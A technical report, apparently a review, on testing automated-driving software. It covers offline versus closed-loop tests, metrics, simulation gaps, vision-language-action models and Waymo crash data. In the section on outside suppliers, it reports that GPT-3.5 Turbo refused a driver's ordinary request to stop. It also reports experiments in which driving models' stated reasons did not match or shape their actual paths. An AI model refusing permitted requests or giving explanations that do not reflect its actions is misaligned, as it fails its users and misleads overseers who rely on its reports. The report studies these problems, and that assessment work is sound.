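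Closed-loop measures also correlate imperfectly with each other. In experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the average share of the distance completed. A car that stops at the first difficulty commits few infractions but completes little of its route. An assessor therefore has to decide which aspect of driving a component score should predict.

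### Failures that each test found and missed

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared offline and closed-loop tests scenario by scenario, because a correlation across many networks does not show which dangerous situations an offline test overlooks. They used two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, and a commercial simulator. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and in the closed loop if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre.

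Of 50 scenarios, Autumn passed 22 offline that it failed in the closed loop, and Chauffeur passed 17 that it failed in the closed loop. Neither network failed a scenario offline and passed it in the closed loop. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios.

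| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed offline, failed in the closed loop | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed offline, passed in the closed loop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures, or two-thirds. When it did report a failure, the car also failed in 74 of 76 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a large offline error predicts dangerous driving, because the networks failed 83% of all the closed-loop runs. An offline test that rejected scenarios at random would have been right about 63 times out of 76. For a network good enough to sell, closed-loop failures would be rare, and an offline alarm might be a much weaker sign of danger.

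Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed failures to small errors that accumulate. In one scenario, the network's steering error was below one degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. At 30 km/h, a car whose heading is off by one degree moves sideways by about 15 centimetres per second, and so drifts 1.5 metres in about ten seconds. In an offline test, the images come from a recorded drive regardless of how the network steers, so the drift never builds up.

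Codevilla and colleagues added up the steering errors over successive images, but this did not improve the correlation with driving success. Summing gives more weight to a steady bias than to errors that point left as often as right, which may largely cancel out and make the car weave only a little. It did not help, possibly because the images still come from the expert's path, so the sum does not measure how the network steers once the car has left that path.

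Closed-loop runs take up to half an hour each in this simulator, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours and used software to derive rules from the results. The best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. The rules also differed between networks, so a developer could not reuse one network's rule for another.

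#### A replication that disagrees

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the 2019 study and reached a different conclusion. They objected that averaging the steering error over a whole scenario hides a few seconds of bad steering when the steering is good for most images. They also questioned the steering angles used as correct labels, because these came from an autopilot that knew the whole road and followed its own path, so it often received different images than the network did.

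Stocco and colleagues looked only at the images from just before the car failed. For each one, they found the most similar image in the labelled training data and used that image's steering angle as the correct answer. The offline errors largely matched the car's failures, with few misses and few false alarms, both in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. In most of the sequences that led to a failure, the errors visibly built up.

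The two results are compatible because a tester can identify the images from just before a failure only after the car has failed. Before running the closed-loop test, a developer has only the average over a dataset, and the earlier study shows how much such an average can miss. Stocco and colleagues provide good evidence for using component tests differently, to trace a vehicle failure back to the network.

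Component tests can also reproduce a planner's failures when they use inputs recorded in whole-vehicle tests. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between software modules during whole-vehicle simulations and rebuilt the planner's inputs from them. Tests of the planner alone then detected the same 658 collisions, and reproducing a failure took 44% to 78% less time. Engineers can therefore check a repair much faster, but they still have to find the collisions first by testing the whole vehicle.

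### Equal scores and unequal danger

The consequences of a detector's error also depend on which object it misses and where that object is. Suppose a test set contains 900 parked cars at least 60 metres away and 100 pedestrians within 30 metres in the lane ahead. Two detectors that each miss 50 of these 1,000 objects both have a recall of 95%.

One detector misses 50 of the distant parked cars. They are not in the lane, and at 50 km/h the vehicle needs only 23 metres to stop, so the detector still has more than 2.5 seconds to find them before they could matter. The other detector misses 50 pedestrians, half of those in the vehicle's path, and if it keeps missing the same people, the vehicle will fail to stop for them.

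Planned paths have the same problem, as Aich and colleagues point out. On a motorway, a path that ends one lane too far to the left and one that ends one lane too far to the right are equally far from the human driver's. If another vehicle is in the left lane, only the first path causes a collision. Recorded driving is also mostly uneventful, so the few images in which an error would be dangerous hardly affect the average.

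Some conventional scores correlate better with driving performance than others. Aich and colleagues report that Schreier and colleagues found an improved correlation between driving scores in CARLA and the nuScenes detection score, which accounts for both the share of objects found and errors such as those in position and speed.

#### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a metric that scores a detector by its influence on a planner. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and the metric compares the two plans, so an error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score.

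If the planner assigns a probability to each possible action, the tester can measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability of an action given the true objects, q is its probability given the detected ones, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose a planner brakes with a probability of 95% when a pedestrian ahead is detected and 10% when the pedestrian is missed. The score for missing the pedestrian is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2.0. Missing a distant parked car might lower the probability of braking from 2% to 1%, which gives a score of 0.004. By this metric, missing the pedestrian is about 500 times worse than missing the car, although each counts as one missed object in the recall.

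People without special training agreed with the new metric significantly more often than with the usual detection metrics. This supports using the metric to measure how serious an error looks to people. Showing that detectors with better scores cause fewer crashes would still require a closed-loop comparison like those for the steering networks.

The score also depends on the planner. When a person steps out 25 metres ahead, a planner that drives at 30 km/h still has room to spare, so one missed frame may hardly change its plan. At 50 km/h it has to brake almost at once, and the same miss changes its plan completely. With a planner that ignored pedestrians, every pedestrian detector would get a perfect score, because missing a pedestrian would never change the plan.

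*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this kind, recommends verifying the planner first and comparing only scores obtained with the same planner. A supplier that sells one detector to two carmakers would need a separate score for each, and a carmaker that updates its planner would have to recalculate the score. Comparing plans in a single frame is also an offline test, so it does not show how errors accumulate.

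Salay and colleagues use patterns of errors instead. One of their examples is a drive in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. A tester can count such drives without running a planner. However, to justify the 20 metres and the 30%, engineers first have to work out how the car would react. The planner therefore affects the choice of pattern rather than the scoring, and an assessor can examine that choice once.

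### Simulators that leave out perception

Many scenario simulators leave out the detector and give the planner a perfect list of objects, so their results would be the same even if the vehicle's detector could not recognise pedestrians.

#### Adding errors to the object list

A developer can make such a test more realistic by adding errors to the list of objects before it reaches the planner. An error model deletes some objects, shifts the positions of others and delays some reports. BMW's simulation of the blocked lane worked in a similar way. The developer can take the error rates from component tests and so use the component evidence in the whole-vehicle test.

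The error model has to reproduce how errors are spread over time as well as how common they are. If the model deletes the pedestrian in the street scene from 10% of frames at random, the pedestrian will almost never be missing from all 12 available frames, so the simulated car will practically always stop in time.

Now suppose that the average miss rate is still 10%, but a missed frame is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The chance of missing all 12 frames is then 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3%, so the car fails to stop in time for about one pedestrian in 32. Both models match the detector's measured miss rate, so a developer who recorded only that rate could not tell which model was more accurate.

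A detector's errors also depend on the scene. An error model that deletes every pedestrian with the same probability would not reproduce a detector that mainly misses children at night. The developer would need separate miss rates for groups such as children at night, and would have to measure them again after retraining the detector.

#### Rendering the sensor data

Other simulators generate artificial camera images or lidar data, which the real detector processes. This tests the whole chain from the sensor data to the brakes, provided that the detector responds to artificial data as it would to real data. The difference between simulated and real results is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gap can mislead testers. They may be too confident in the car if the simulator is easier than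 reality, or spend time on faults the car does not have if the simulator has unrealistic flaws.

Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video in which the driver had steered in a similar way. They then compared the average error of each of their three steering networks on the two sets of images.

| Network | Average difference in steering error | Pairs that differed by less than 2.5 degrees |
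|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7 degrees | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 2.0 degrees | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 0.6 degrees | 96.7% |

They concluded that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones. This seems generous for Chauffeur, because the limit for passing the offline test was 2.5 degrees, and an average difference of 2.0 degrees can easily turn a pass into a failure. In the third of pairs that differed by more than the limit, the error was always larger on the simulated images, so the simulator would mainly have produced false alarms. All the real video was filmed in sunny weather, so the comparison provides no evidence about simulated rain, fog or snow.

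Stocco and colleagues reduced the gap by using a neural network to make the simulated images look more like photographs. The distributions of steering errors on the two kinds of images, which had differed significantly in the original study, were then statistically indistinguishable in many cases.

Simulated tests need realistic vehicle motion as well as realistic images. Researchers can check the motion cheaply with the Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) uses it to compare virtual and physical tests because it has a matching simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a study in which three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the real and simulated cars.

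This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a distribution of steering angles does not show when each angle occurred. A car that starts every turn one second late can have the same distribution as one that turns on time, and still leave the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that physical tests with small cars do not by themselves show that the results apply to full-size vehicles.

Few studies in the wider literature show whether the gap between simulation and reality changes a test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 76% try to reduce the gap. Only 61 report more than one of four types of measure: sensor data or perception, the driving software's behaviour, the vehicle's movement, and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not necessarily show that a difference in the images caused a difference in the verdict. A study may show that its artificial streets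 look more realistic without testing whether the car would pass the same tests on a real street.

Terms such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not specify which parts of a test were real, because a real on-board computer may be processing artificial images, and a real car may be reacting to virtual pedestrians. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record separately whether the road, the other road users, the perception input, the localization, the vehicle's movement and the computer were real or simulated. To assess a claim about a pedestrian detector, an assessor would first check whether the perception input was real.

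### Component errors that the vehicle masks

A vehicle can also pass a test in which its detector or steering network performs badly. Ul Haq and colleagues found only two such cases in 270 runs, and the car did not really recover in either. The average steering errors were just above the limit, and the car stayed in its lane only because the simulated road was short. Stocco and colleagues also found few cases where an offline failure occurred without a vehicle failure, although they note that the whole system can compensate for some large errors.

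In a clearer example from the experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, one network completed 23 of 25 trips in the town where the networks had trained, while another with half its mean squared error completed only 19. A developer who chose between them by this offline error would have rejected the network that drove better.

Vehicles are often designed to mask component errors. In the stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues, the tracker bridges short gaps in the detector's output. The measured miss rate is 5.2%. If misses are independent, a 55-frame approach contains about three on average and 95% of approaches contain at least one, so nearly every successful stop includes a miss.

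This tolerance makes the vehicle safer, but it also means that whole-vehicle tests need many runs to reveal that a detector has got worse. If retraining raised the miss rate to 15%, the upper limit on the probability of a dangerous gap would rise, by the formula of Salay and colleagues, from less than one in a million to about 3% per approach. Even if the car did fail in 3% of approaches, a tester making 20 runs would more often than not record 20 passes, as before.

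The same 20 runs contain about 1,100 frames. The number of missed frames would rise from about 57 to 165, and a developer who logged the detector's output during the runs would notice the change at once. The developer could also use the log to find the longest gap in detection in each run, and so see how close the car came to losing the object.

Logging takes little effort on a test track or in a simulator, where the tester knows the true position of every object. On public roads, someone has to work out those positions afterwards by labelling the recordings or comparing them with data from other sensors.

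## Learned planners and end-to-end driving models

A tester can check a detector's output against the true positions of pedestrians, but there is no single correct plan to check a planner's output against, because several plans may be equally safe. For example, when a person steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the planner may brake at once, brake a little later and harder, or slow down and move over if the next lane is free. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a planned path, so there may also be no list of detected pedestrians to check.

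### Scoring plans without a correct answer

Many researchers evaluate a planner by its displacement error, the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took in the recording. A planner therefore scores worse if it chooses a different lane from the human, even when that lane is safe.

The alternative is to state what every acceptable plan must have in common and to check each plan against that. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark on which Poh and colleagues later measured the effect of familiar streets. Its score is

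no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A path that hits a pedestrian scores zero, however smooth it is. A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 92 out of 100. A car that stands still for no reason could score 7/12, or 58. The weights reflect a judgement about how much to value caution, so an assessor has to examine them as well as the result.

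For a planner, component assurance can consist of evidence that its plans stay within stated limits. Experiments are needed to determine whether such evidence predicts safe driving.

### Accurate forecasts and poor driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests the same planners offline and in closed loop on nuPlan, which is built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving and gives each planner a detailed map. The offline score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human driver's path. In the closed-loop test, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds, and the score depends on collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

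| Planner | How it works | Offline | Closed loop, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network, given the car's own motion and the centre line of its route | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Handwritten rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based proposals and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
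| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned changes to the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best offline score, even though it receives no information about other road users. But in closed-loop driving, its small errors build up and can take the car off the road. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old, drove better than all the purely learned planners.

PDM-Hybrid shows that an offline score may be only weakly related to how well a planner drives. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and changes only what comes later. The simulated car's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drives as it does with PDM-Closed, but the offline score doubles from 42 to 84.

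The closed-loop score has weaknesses too. PDM-Closed chooses among its proposals with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula, which probably explains part of its lead. Replaying the human's recorded drive scores 94 when the other traffic also follows the recording, but the same drive scores only 80 when the traffic reacts, because the replayed car cannot respond when simulated traffic does something new.

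*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with end-to-end models on nuScenes. It compared two camera-based models, UniAD and VAD, with Ego-MLP, which uses only the car's own motion and the driving command.

| Model | Average displacement error | Paths that hit another object | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
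| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, which uses no camera input, does as well as the camera models on the two usual measures, largely because the car drives straight on in 73.9% of nuScenes. On the measure that Li and colleagues added (last column), UniAD does best and Ego-MLP does worse than both camera models.

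Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blanks. Its object-detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading, by contrast, raised the error to 3.19 metres. They describe the planning as largely unaffected by the blank images, but the share of paths that hit something rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. The cameras mattered in the scenes where there was something to avoid, which were too few to change the average error much.

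### Testing whether a planner recovers

A conventional offline test never shows the planner what the road looks like after its own mistake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds such views without running a full simulator. The planner first plans from a real scene, and a simple simulation moves the car along that path for four seconds. The planner then plans again from artificial camera images, rendered in advance from positions around the point that the human driver reached, up to two metres to either side. Each of these plans gets a score, and the scores from positions closest to the end of the first path count most. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the later scores, so a first score of 0.9 and an average of 0.5 give 0.45.

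Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. It leaves about 20% of the variation unexplained, while the single-stage test leaves about 30%. Computing the score takes only 13 planning steps per scene instead of 80.

All 83 planners received the true positions of other road users, so the correlation is unproven for models that plan from camera images, even though the method is meant for them. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads, and they do not penalize a rule violation if the human driver committed it too.

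The method does expose models that barely use their sensors. On its leaderboard of difficult scenes in March 2026, Ego-MLP scored 14.1, the end-to-end model DrivoR scored 54.5, and PDM-Closed, which was given true positions, scored 56.6. The sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions of LTF, an older camera-based model, fell from 96.2 in the recorded scenes to 77.7 from the displaced positions.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for end-to-end models on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as an offline test because the model plans once and receives no feedback. The two benchmarks ranked the eight models with complete data similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation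 between displacement error and Bench2Drive results, calculated on seven models, was too weak to distinguish from chance.

With only eight models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.98, by a standard approximation. NAVSIM's progress term had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and its collision term only 0.45. The offline collision term may still predict collisions, because the driving score combines the distance completed with several kinds of penalty, and all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate.

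The SafeDrive model had the best collision term but ranked only fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because they also report that the protocol used for this comparison counts slow driving separately.

In Waymo research, offline error and closed-loop failures had a consistent relationship within one family of models but not across different designs. If this holds more widely, a developer can use offline scores to compare successive versions of its own model, but an assessor cannot use them to compare two companies' models.

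### Readable outputs from a single network

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes the industry's move from separate modules to large unified models. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, presents the move as a way to avoid overcomplicated pipelines. It also recommends adding uncertainty estimates and guardrails to generative AI systems.

Many end-to-end models keep extra outputs that people can read, such as a map of the drivable area or boxes around vehicles. Engineers can score these outputs against labels, as they would score a separate detector. It is harder to show that the planned path depends on them. When VAD, one such model, was given blank images, its boxes were worthless, but most of its planned paths changed little.

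Cao and colleagues separated the two differently, by giving LTF real images, artificial images from the same position and artificial images from displaced positions. The perception score measures how well the model's map matches the true one.

| Images | Perception score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Artificial, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial, displaced position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

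Artificial images lowered the perception score by 8.4 points but hardly affected planning. Moving the car lowered the planning score by almost 17 points but hardly affected perception. An assessor who relied on the readable map would have worried about the artificial images and overlooked the effect of moving the car.

Such outputs remain useful for finding faults. If the model draws no box around a pedestrian whom the car then hits, engineers know where to start looking. But a box around the pedestrian is not evidence that the pedestrian affected the planned path.

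### Rules beside the model

A developer can also place handwritten rules alongside the learned planner. PDM-Closed has a simple rule that makes it brake as hard as it can if even its best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds. Engineers can test this rule separately with artificial paths and objects and review its code by conventional methods, without needing to know how a network produced the path.

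The rule still needs the pedestrian's position. In nuPlan it receives the true position, but on the street it would depend on a perception component. If that component is the end-to-end model itself, missing a pedestrian can make both the planned path and the check fail, a common-cause failure like the one in the three-sensor vote.

Correcting a planned path can also create a new danger. UniAD has an optional step that moves the path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step lowered the share of paths that hit something from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share that crossed the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The step had no rule about the road edge. A developer who measured only collisions with other objects would have seen an improvement.

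Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports on a service from Ignite by Forvia Hella and Oxford Semantic Technologies that translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and checks the car's actions against them. The companies say that manufacturers could use the results for European type approval, and that engineers would see exactly why a vehicle acted as it did. The claim about type approval is plausible for laws that a computer can check, such as a speed limit. The claim about engineers is too strong if a neural network produced the path, because checking the path against the rules can show that it was legal but not why the network produced it. The article gives no test results.

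### Models that state reasons

A vision-language-action model processes camera images, generates text about the scene and produces a path. For example, it might generate the sentence "The car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing." If the path depended on that sentence, an assessor would have a readable interface inside the network.

NVIDIA built the training data for one such model with this aim. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), each text is tied to one driving decision and names only causes the model could already have observed. This makes the examples clear, but it does not guarantee that the trained model uses its own text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs compute the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text.

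#### Changing the reasons

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that do pass their reasoning text, or a representation of it, to the planner. They kept the images the same, edited the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model recompute the path. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and, for comparison, also blanked the cameras.

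| Model | Change in path: text deleted | Change in path: wrong decision inserted | Change in path: cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| ORION (on a different dataset) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning, but even reversing the decision in the text changed the path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

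Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited models went in the direction given in their output. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

The coin-toss result may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. The test records only which side the path ends on, and the published examples from Alpamayo-1.5 are small moves within a lane. A car that nudges right on a road that bends left still ends up on the left. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests it was mostly describing turns.

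In a third experiment, the researchers erased from the images the object the model had named as its reason. The new text consistently left out the object, but the new path did not always follow the new text.

#### Other evidence for and against

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a study in the CARLA simulator, which concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions but ORION's does not. This largely agrees with the editing experiment, in which Alpamayo 1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning. The CARLA study compared the reasoning text with speeding up and slowing down, so it does not contradict the poor result for left and right.

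*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment in which small changes to the input images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while its written reasons stayed the same. An assessor who read only those reasons would have missed the change in the model's actions.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, the share of correct answers correlated only weakly (−0.1) with the error of the planned path. With 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relation is possible. When the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones, the path did not change at all, but they tried this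 on only one scene.

The experiments do not support using the model's stated reason as evidence of why the car acted. AutoVLA's text usually matched the direction of its path, but changing the text hardly changed the path. The two may match because both come from the same view of the scene.

#### Whether the path should follow the text

Making the path follow the text more closely would not necessarily make the car safer. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's texts matched the scene. If the text wrongly states that a crossing is clear, a car that follows it may hit a pedestrian, while a car whose path depends on the images may still stop. The paper proposes adjusting how strongly the text influences each step instead of trusting or rejecting it completely.

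Other researchers try to improve the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for giving faithful reasons. The model was trained on American data and tested on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. Another language model judges whether the reasons are faithful, so an assessor would also need evidence that its judgments are reliable. In NVIDIA's *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), the model drafts an action, reasons about it and revises it before the car moves. Its developers report up to 17.6% better path accuracy. This is evidence that the revision step helps planning, but it does not show that the text describes the plan accurately.

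*Drive the Thoughts* instead proposes comparing the model's text with its path while the car is driving. This check could catch a model that outputs text about braking and then accelerates. It would miss the error if neither the text nor the path accounted for a pedestrian.

### Language models from outside suppliers

Some designs use a general-purpose language model that the carmaker did not train. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined how far existing standards help with such designs. They tested Talk2Drive, open-source software in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's command and a language model chooses a script that controls the car. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models.

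| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105 s | 1.5 km |

In the street scene the car has about 1.2 seconds to spare, so none of these models could be part of the braking chain. Under ISO 21448, engineers can treat the delay as a functional insufficiency, then choose faster hardware or a faster model and keep testing, but Feakins and colleagues judge these measures incomplete for a language model. The longest delay matters more than the average, and 30 commands give little evidence of how long it could be.

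GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused to stop when the driver said "Stop here please", replying that it could not assist with the request. Feakins and colleagues attribute such refusals to the supplier's general training of the model. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to the problem, under "value alignment", which means that the system behaves in line with human values and the user's intent. One of its suggestions is reward modelling, a form of further training that requires large resources and is usually done by the supplier. Another is to specify values, which for a bought-in model mostly means writing instructions into its prompt. Feakins and colleagues consider this approach untested in safety-critical settings.

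A bought-in model also breaks the chain of evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on. The standard's lifecycle links each safety requirement to a dataset requirement, but the carmaker cannot inspect or change data that the supplier collected from the web for other purposes. Further training does not solve this, because even harmless-looking training data can change a language model's behaviour in unintended ways, as Feakins and colleagues note.

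Two of the 30 commands show why testing the complete chain is not enough either. In both cases, the system acted on a command that the recogniser had failed to transcribe correctly. The recogniser turned "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" into the word "you", but the language model still made the correct choice to stop, so a test of the car's behaviour would have recorded a success. When the driver asked to slow down and move right, the recogniser returned no text, and another model chose a dangerous lane change to the left.

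Feakins and colleagues present these examples as proof that the failures can occur, not as estimates of how often they do, and the software belongs to a research project. The examples still show what a carmaker would have to control.

### Behaviour alone, or still a component

These designs have sharpened the disagreement over whole-vehicle assessment. One view is that if a network has no internal interfaces, an assessor can examine only its behaviour. For example, engineers cannot measure a pedestrian detector's miss rate if the network has no separate detector. The experiments support this view for the inside of the network, because readable maps, boxes and reasons can all be right while the path is wrong.

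Even when the driving model is a single network, engineers can test it apart from the vehicle by changing its inputs and measuring its outputs. Blanking VAD's cameras, displacing LTF's viewpoint and leaving a city out of the training data are all tests of a component, and none needs an internal interface. Whole-vehicle assessment would probably also expose a model that barely uses its cameras, because the car would soon fail on the road. On straight, empty streets, however, the car might drive well for a long time, and its eventual failure would not by itself reveal the cause.

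The opposing view is that the network is still a component with its own data, training and version history, and that a developer can give evidence about each. The nuScenes results support the point about data, because anyone who had counted the straight drives beforehand could have predicted that a high score would be weak evidence of how well a model turns or avoids people.

Chembu and colleagues' results support the point about version history. They compared driving models with the general-purpose models these were built from. Training for driving reduced the share of correct answers to causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points, with the largest drop in Alpamayo-1.5. Two models built from the same original differed by 9 points, which the researchers attribute to the rewards used in training. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, since the test marked answers wrong if its software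 could not interpret them. It is also unclear whether the drop affects driving, because the answers hardly correlated with path error.

The main weakness of the second view is that nobody has converted evidence about data and training into a crash rate for a car with an end-to-end model, although that evidence has revealed real defects. For a closed model from an outside supplier, the carmaker may not even have the evidence. Unless the contract provides access to the data and notice of every change, the carmaker can rely only on tests of inputs and outputs, run-time monitors and the behaviour of the car.

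The argument that links component errors to vehicle risk can still be used for learned planners and end-to-end models, but it takes more work. Risk is still the product of exposure, error pattern and crash probability if the error pattern is redefined as a run of plans that fail to brake. Measuring that pattern requires closed-loop tests. The developer also can no longer save work by voting among separate sensor channels, because one network that combines all the sensors has no separate miss rates to multiply. A checker with its own sensor and its own simple perception could save some of that work, provided the developer can show that it does not miss the same pedestrians as the network.

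## Crash rates, crash investigations and recalls

The crash rate of a fleet in service can be measured directly, whatever software its cars run. The strongest evidence for whole-vehicle assessment comes from Waymo, which has driven far enough without human drivers to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its own crash data come from the reports that companies must file with the US regulator NHTSA.

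| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

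The counts in the first three rows follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals were calculated for this report from the counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

Waymo's researchers also publish their comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the estimate has changed little while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

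The result also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate per million miles is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and the gap is mostly due to the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%, so an error in the correction could change the size of the benefit but would be unlikely to reverse it.

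#### Who else has checked

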